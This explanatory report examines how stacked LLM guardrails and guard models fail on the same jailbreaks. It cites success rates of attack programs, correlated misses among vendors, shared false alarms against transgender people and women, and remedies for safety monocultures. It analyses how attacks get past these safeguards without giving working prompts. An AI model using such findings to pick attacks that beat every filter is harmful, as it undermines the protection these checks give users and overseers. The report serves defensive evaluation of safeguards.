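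When stacked filters make the same errors, they miss more attacks but block fewer harmless messages than if their errors were independent. If each of two filters wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, together they flag 3.96% if their errors are independent but only 2% if they flag the same messages. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them, compared with the 81 expected if their refusals were independent. But combining them into a stack added enough refusals to more than cancel this benefit.

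These rates also depend on the attacker. A second attack program got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A vendor that tested its stack against only the first program would have badly overestimated how well its strongest layer blocks attacks.

It is hard to know how far the results apply to current products. Vicuna-7B is small and old, and its weak refusals left the safeguards to stop most attacks. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, another small model from 2023 that refuses more readily. Attacks on it succeeded only about 15% of the time without safeguards, and the baseline correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between runs, too much to compare pairs of safeguards. The six-safeguard stack again did worse than tests of the individual safeguards implied. Both experiments used single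 messages, so they did not cover long conversations or agents with tools.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found larger benefits from layering when the attacks did not adapt to the defences. One input guard reduced successful attacks by 54% and another by 80%. Together they reduced them by 87%, and adding a third guard raised the reduction to 94%. If the first two guards failed independently, about 9% of the originally successful attacks would still succeed, compared with the 13% that did. The comparison is rough because each figure averages several attacks, but it suggests that adding the second guard delivered most of the gain expected from independent guards.

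Their three recommended combinations were also far less disruptive, wrongly refusing between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts on two small models from 2026. The 83% refusal rate therefore reflects one unusually restrictive combination rather than the usual effect of using several layers.

### How unrelated filters can miss the same attacks

Two filters can fail together without sharing code, training data or a method, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a company receives 1,000 attacks, 900 of them easy to detect and 100 hard. Each of two filters misses 5% of the easy attacks and 55% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Within each group, the filters' errors are independent. On average, both filters miss about two of the same easy attacks (900 × 0.05²) and 30 of the same hard ones (100 × 0.55²). Their joint miss rate is therefore about 3.3%, more than three times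 the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and compare the outputs, assuming that separate teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, then ran every program on a million random test cases.

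Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct in more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The programmers who shared mistakes came from both universities. For example, several made the same false assumption about comparing angles, and more than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line.

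Knight and Leveson suggest, as one possible explanation, that some parts of any problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They find that engineers who assume independence may overestimate how reliable the combined system is, but they don't conclude that redundancy is useless.

Difficulty seems to explain part of why AI safeguards fail on the same cases, but estimates of how much vary widely. In the Vicuna experiment, the average correlation between safeguards, excluding pairs with the guard model, fell by 71% after controlling for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards. On Llama 2, it fell by 34%. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how the study measures difficulty and whether a request for human review counts as a catch.

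Difficulty explains much less in two studies of LLMs that judge other kinds of text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. As a panel, they did far worse than equally accurate independent judges would have, and difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had leading models choose the better of two answers. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between the models' errors almost unchanged on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

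None of these studies shows that the unexplained part comes from a shared mechanism. The researchers can measure difficulty only indirectly, usually by checking how often other models fail on the same case, and a poor measure will leave some of the effect of difficulty unexplained.

An attack can also be hard for one kind of guardrail to catch and easy for another. For example, two text filters would both miss the polite request to redirect a neighbour's order, but a rule about account ownership would stop it. This may be partly why Yang's rules and judges overlapped so little, although one rule layer is too small a sample to show that mixing methods generally works.

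### Is defence in depth a reason to adopt the common stack?

Defence in depth is a good reason to want more than one safeguard, but a much weaker reason to choose the particular set that most vendors sell, because the multiplication argument requires the layers to fail on different attacks. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, before their 2026 study security researchers had not measured this for any pair of LLM safeguards. Vendors had been selling input and output filters for more than three years by then. They may have had private results, but there was no public measurement of independence to persuade them.

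Layers in the common stack often resemble one another. A cloud customer can run the same vendor's harm filter, with the same categories, on both the prompt and the answer. If those categories don't include cyberattacks, the filter may miss both a request for malware and the reply that provides it, even though the list of features would show two layers.

An output filter checks the model's answer, which isn't available to an input filter. In NVIDIA's 2023 trial on an older OpenAI model, adding an output filter stopped about three quarters of the harmful prompts that had succeeded against an input filter alone, although the trial included no adaptive attacks.

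On the furniture shop's invented day, its filter misses 10 of 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 198 of 9,900 harmless ones. If the shop adds a second filter with the same error rates, and the two overlap as much as Yang's pair of judges, about five harmful messages get through instead of 10. With independent filters, only one would. The second filter could also raise the number of harmless messages flagged to 396 if the false alarms don't overlap. Catching about five more harmful messages could mean stopping up to 198 more harmless ones, which might be worthwhile if the harmful messages could cause serious injury but probably not if they were just rude.

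To find out which case applies, the shop would have to run both filters on the same harmful messages and count those that both miss. It would need a large collection, since even Yang's seven joint misses in 560 cases are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%. It would also have to test the full stack on ordinary customer messages, because testing each safeguard separately can't reveal refusals that arise only when they work together.

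## What are the risks and benefits of many vendors sharing the same safeguards?

The furniture shop can test whether its own two filters miss the same attacks, but it can't find out whether thousands of other businesses have the same weakness. If they do, the market is a safety monoculture, in which many systems depend on the same safeguards or have the same weaknesses. The term is adapted from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to similar systems, such as those whose developers used the same training data. The broader definition suits guardrails better because it can include the three large clouds, which have no documented component in common, as well as vendors that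 rent the same filter.

### Ten vendors and one attack

Suppose ten vendors each sell a filter, and each filter has a 5% chance of missing a particular attack. The chance that the attack gets through somewhere, or everywhere, depends on how many different filters there are:

| | At least one vendor's filter misses | All ten miss | Average number that miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten independent filters | 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) | About 1 in 10 trillion (0.05¹⁰) | 0.5 |
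| Two independent filters, each sold by five vendors | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| One filter sold by all ten | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

Sharing a filter changes whether failures happen separately or together. It doesn't by itself make the typical customer less safe, because the average is the same in every row.

Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only one vendor's filter to fail. If each filter had an independent 5% chance of failing, ten different filters would give that person a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% if all ten vendors used the same one. But someone who wants to steal data from as many shops as possible would rather face identical filters, because an attack that works on one shop works on all of them. Customers also have a harder time recovering when every filter fails at once, since they can't switch to a vendor whose filter still works.

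The same trade-off applies when an attacker keeps trying new attacks. If all ten vendors use the same filter, the attacker needs 20 attacks on average to find one that works, and that attack works against all ten vendors. If the filters are independent and the attacker tries each attack on all ten, the first success comes after about 2.5 attacks on average. Getting past every filter at least once takes about 58.

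### Can each firm's best choice make the group worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a monoculture can cause harm even without an attack. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

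If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, so it is affected by the same mistakes. Making its own ranking would have given it a second opinion. The theorem requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must still be better on average than the second name on that list. The second firm must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate competitor is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators and that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if neither used it.

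This result doesn't carry over directly to guardrails. Two firms can't hire the same person, but they can both block the same abusive message without interfering with each other. For the result to apply, firms would have to affect each other in some other way, such as through an attacker who finds a weakness at one firm and reuses it at the next. A firm that picks the most accurate filter on the market has no reason to consider that its choice makes such attacks more profitable.

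Even in hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one class of hiring markets and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### Do rival products fail on the same cases?

Bommasani and colleagues tested the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems with common components will tend to fail the same people. They first trained small models on German credit records and US census data. Some models learned from the same records, while others learned from separate samples of the same data. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, but individual error rates were nearly identical, so a buyer who compared only those rates would have missed the difference.

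Sharing a parent model had less consistent effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the failures of models that the researchers trained from scratch overlapped more than those of models they adapted from a common parent, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. On language tasks, the overlap was greatest when the researchers left the parent unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Retraining all the parent's parameters reduced the overlap, but so did a method that left 99.92% of them unchanged. Two guard models descended from Llama Guard could therefore share many failures or relatively few, and the number of parameters they have in common is a poor predictor of how many.

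Commercial systems from rival companies also fail together. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, analysed records of nine commercial systems that judged sentiment in text, recognised spoken commands or identified emotions in faces. Three companies' systems had worked on each dataset. Multiplying their error rates gives the share of items that all three would get wrong if their errors were independent:

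| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong if independent | All actually wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotion (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

The three systems failed together between four and 43 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The sentiment systems came from Amazon, Baidu and Google, so competitors in two countries shared these failures. Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for the difficulty of the inputs, so their figures show how often no other vendor's system would have worked for a customer, but not why the systems failed together.

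In the same study, ordinary product improvements did little to fix these joint failures. When Amazon improved its sentiment system between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 more items in one dataset than before, and none of them were items that both competitors had got wrong. Across all the improvements, items that every other system got wrong made up 27% of the errors a vendor could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. If guardrails behave similarly, every vendor could report steady progress while the attacks that get past all of them remain.

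This kind of overlap can occur without shared software. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with AI models on images of skin disease and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than the models' did.

Large language models also make many of the same errors, and the more accurate models overlap most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of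 no public link between them.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't translate directly into missed attacks, because a filter that can only allow or block a message can make only one kind of mistake on any given message. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation is a closer comparison. In it, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but using different models did not give everyone a fresh chance at each firm.

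### How much does common ancestry matter?

Two vendors that build the same kind of filter separately might still end up with the same weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tests a closely related question, but with models' own refusals rather than filters.

A developer first pretrains a language model on a huge body of text and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took 75 small models that another research group had pretrained on 25 collections of text, with three models per collection, each from a different random starting point. They made two versions of each model with the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured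 how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that work on them | Success of the first model's most effective prompts on the second, relative to the first |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93% |
| Different text and separate runs | 0.779 | 92% |

Two copies of one pretrained model had almost identical weaknesses. A model pretrained separately on the same text had noticeably different weaknesses, and changing the text as well made little further difference. Of 91 types of attack, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

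The similarities are as relevant to a monoculture as the differences that the paper's title emphasises. Even with different text and separate runs, the tenth of prompts most effective against one model kept 92% of their success on another. Some attacks are strong against nearly every model. Removing the average strength of each attack type and the average difficulty of each request widened the gap between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs from 0.210 to 0.525.

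This suggests that two vendors' filters will probably miss nearly the same attacks if both vendors retrain the same guard model in similar ways. If the vendors instead train separate filters for the same function, the filters will probably have different worst weaknesses, but an attack that works well on one may still work fairly well on the other. Separate development would then protect customers better against an attack tuned to one product than against one that works well on filters in general.

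Real filters could overlap less than these models, which all had the same architecture and mostly the same safety training. Vendors also define harms differently, and some use fixed rules. But real filters could instead overlap more, because Chang and colleagues' models had at most a billion parameters, and Kim and colleagues found more agreement among larger models.

### Blocking the same people

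Shared mistakes include false alarms. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three open guard models on sentences from the public web. Organisations on three continents had released these models, with different harm taxonomies, but all three flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often:

| Guard model | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
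|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are far higher than a customer would see on ordinary text, because they cover only sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had already flagged. One of those filters was a list of sexual words. The sentences about different groups may also have differed in content, so some of the extra flags could be correct.

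Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were mistakes, but the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The annotators were also judging whether to remove the text from training data, rather than whether a chatbot should block it.

Llama Guard agreed only moderately with the other two models on which sentences to flag, though all three flagged the same groups more often. A transgender user whose message is blocked by one filter might therefore get it past another, but all three would still block transgender users more often than other users. Developers can also use filters to remove text before training a model. In the study, a list of sexual words flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often, as the guard models did, but a list of slurs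 flagged sentences about transgender people less often. If a developer uses the list of sexual words, the training data could include less text about these groups, and the finished product could then block them more often.

An earlier audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern after sending about five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. All five blocked too many replies that challenged hate speech and too many posts in which people reclaimed slurs against their own group. They also missed too much hate speech that used hints and stereotypes instead of explicit insults. Some of these services are older than the vendors' current guardrails, but the same kinds of error had spread across the market without any documented sharing of a classifier.

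A diverse market is particularly useful to people whose harmless questions get blocked. Suppose ten chatbots each have a 5% chance of blocking a harmless medical question. If their errors are independent, someone who tries all ten will almost certainly get an answer, but if the filters are identical, 5% of such questions will get no answer anywhere. Being able to switch chatbots also helps an attacker, who needs only one filter to fail. Switching is less useful at the furniture shop, because a rival shop can't find a customer's late order.

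### The software monoculture debate

Security specialists had a similar argument about Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that nearly all personal computers ran the same operating system and therefore had the same flaws. A computer worm, which copies itself from one machine to another, didn't need to identify the kind of computer it had reached, and each infected machine then attacked others. A spare computer would protect a business against a random breakdown, but not against a worm that could infect both machines.

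"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system run on more than half the computers in a government or critical industry. It also recommended that Microsoft publish the specifications other companies needed to make compatible products.

Their report had political as well as technical critics. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that they may have undermined their independence by publishing with an industry association that had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

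The technical objections are more useful for thinking about guardrails. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith compared businesses to an airline, which standardises its aircraft to save money on purchasing and maintenance rather than buying as many types as possible in case one has a design fault. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg argued that a company running several operating systems takes on the security problems of all of them.

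Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later agreed with some of this criticism. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still had different settings, updates and defences. He also argued that experts could protect one system better than less skilled staff could protect two, and that two systems provide little more diversity than one.

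The ten-vendor example partly supports him. Splitting the vendors between two filters cuts the chance of all ten failing from 5% to 0.25%, but it nearly doubles the chance of at least five failing, from 5% to 9.75%. A regulator who feared a total failure would value the split much more than one who feared any large failure.

The original argument is also weaker for guardrails than for operating systems because a jailbreak doesn't normally copy itself from one chatbot to another. Attackers can share it online, but somebody has to use it each time. Agents that exchange messages might be more like the computers of 2003. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a single hostile prompt could make many agents fail at once if they run on the same or similar models. Its main evidence is Kim and colleagues' work on multiple-choice and hiring tasks, which makes the danger plausible but doesn't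 measure an attack spreading between agents.

### What vendors and customers gain from sharing

A shared filter can get much more testing than any one vendor could do alone, but only if someone does that testing. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, so testing ten different filters for as long would take 17,000 hours.

Sharing can also speed up repairs. When Microsoft fixes a weakness in its harm filter, UiPath's customers can benefit without UiPath having to find the weakness or train a new model. Downloaded guard models need more work because each business must install the new version itself, and some may delay. Geer and colleagues noted that when the Slammer worm struck ordinary software, the repair had been available for six months. A central update can also spread mistakes, and newer versions of a filter are sometimes worse at particular tasks,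 as Kang and colleagues found with Llama Guard.

Common interfaces and harm categories make it easier for customers to compare filters and switch between them, without requiring every vendor to use the same detector. Aucsmith described computer security in similar terms, with varied defences behind standard interfaces, and Geer and colleagues wanted published interfaces for much the same reason. Guardrail vendors could agree on how an application sends text to a filter and receives a verdict, while competing on how the filter classifies the text.

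Small firms probably gain the most from sharing safeguards. OpenAI needed about 60,000 labelled examples from its own traffic to make its first classifier reasonably good at detecting self-harm, and the furniture shop could not collect that many. If ten small vendors replaced a shared filter that misses 5% of attacks with their own filters that each miss 15%, an attack tried on all ten would succeed against an average of 1.5 vendors, up from 0.5. The chance of it succeeding against all ten would fall to almost zero, but most of their customers would be less safe.

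### Comparing the remedies

Vendors, customers and regulators could reduce the risk of shared failures without giving up all these benefits. The options differ greatly in cost and in how much evidence supports them:

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Combine different kinds of check | More checks to run and maintain, and more false alarms | Promising results from one test on agents |
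| Combine models from different companies | Another model call for each check | Several studies find gains, but much smaller ones than independence would give |
| Limit any one filter's share of the market | Some customers must use a worse filter | No tests on guardrails |
| Disclose shared components | Vendors reveal their suppliers | A detection method works on small research models |
| Count joint misses in benchmarks | Little, once several filters have run on the same prompts | The method reveals shared failures, but nobody has shown that vendors then fix them |
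| Share incident reports | Staff time, privacy protection and the risk of helping attackers | No direct tests on guardrails |

The argument for combining different kinds of safeguard is that a mediocre one can add more protection than a good one if it fails on different cases from those already in place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes this argument about methods for training safe AI systems. Its analysis is theoretical and did not measure failure rates, but a simple calculation illustrates the point. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both. Replacing the second filter with a rule that misses 20% but fails independently would reduce that to 2%.

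In Yang's experiment, a set of rules complemented an LLM judge much better than a second judge did, which suggests that such rules exist for at least some tasks. Yang also cites earlier research that measured the gain from combining different antivirus engines, so there is an established way to study this. Dung and Mai suggest another option, which is to keep alternative methods in reserve. A vendor could maintain a second, tested filter and switch to it if attackers defeated the first. Its customers would avoid the delay and false alarms of running both every day.

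Buying models from different companies is easier, but it may give a false sense of independence. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five models achieved less than half the reliability gain that would have been possible if their errors were independent. For a high-risk use, even that smaller gain might be worth the cost of four more models.

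A limit on market share, like the one Geer and colleagues proposed, would be expensive and easy to get wrong. A regulator who counted brands would treat UiPath and Microsoft as separate suppliers, even though both use Microsoft's filter. So the limit would have to apply to components, which vendors often don't disclose. It would also force some customers away from the best filter, and the harm from that could outweigh the benefit of diversity.

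Disclosure would be an easier first step, and outsiders might eventually be able to check it. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from by looking at which prompts worked on it. They matched all 75 correctly with the full set of prompts, and 98% with a random 50. Testers might be able to use the same method to detect that two commercial guard models share a parent. But the researchers only matched models that had received the same safety training in a different order, so the method might fail on a model that a vendor had retrained more heavily.

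Benchmarks could reveal shared weaknesses even where vendors refuse to disclose anything. Waibl and colleagues ran 24 systems on the same harmful prompts, so they already have the data to count how many prompts all the leading filters missed. Publishing that number beside each detection rate would give buyers a much better idea of whether adding a second product would help. It would also give vendors a reason to work on the attacks that everyone misses, which Toups and colleagues' results suggest they would otherwise neglect.

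Shared incident reports could do the same for attacks that no benchmark includes. Each vendor would report serious attacks that its filters missed to a common body, which could check whether the same attacks worked on other products and warn their makers. The body could also collect reports of wrongly blocked requests, which each vendor would otherwise hear about only from its own customers. It would need to remove private data and keep new attacks confidential until vendors had repaired their filters, since a list of attacks that beat every product would be very useful to attackers.
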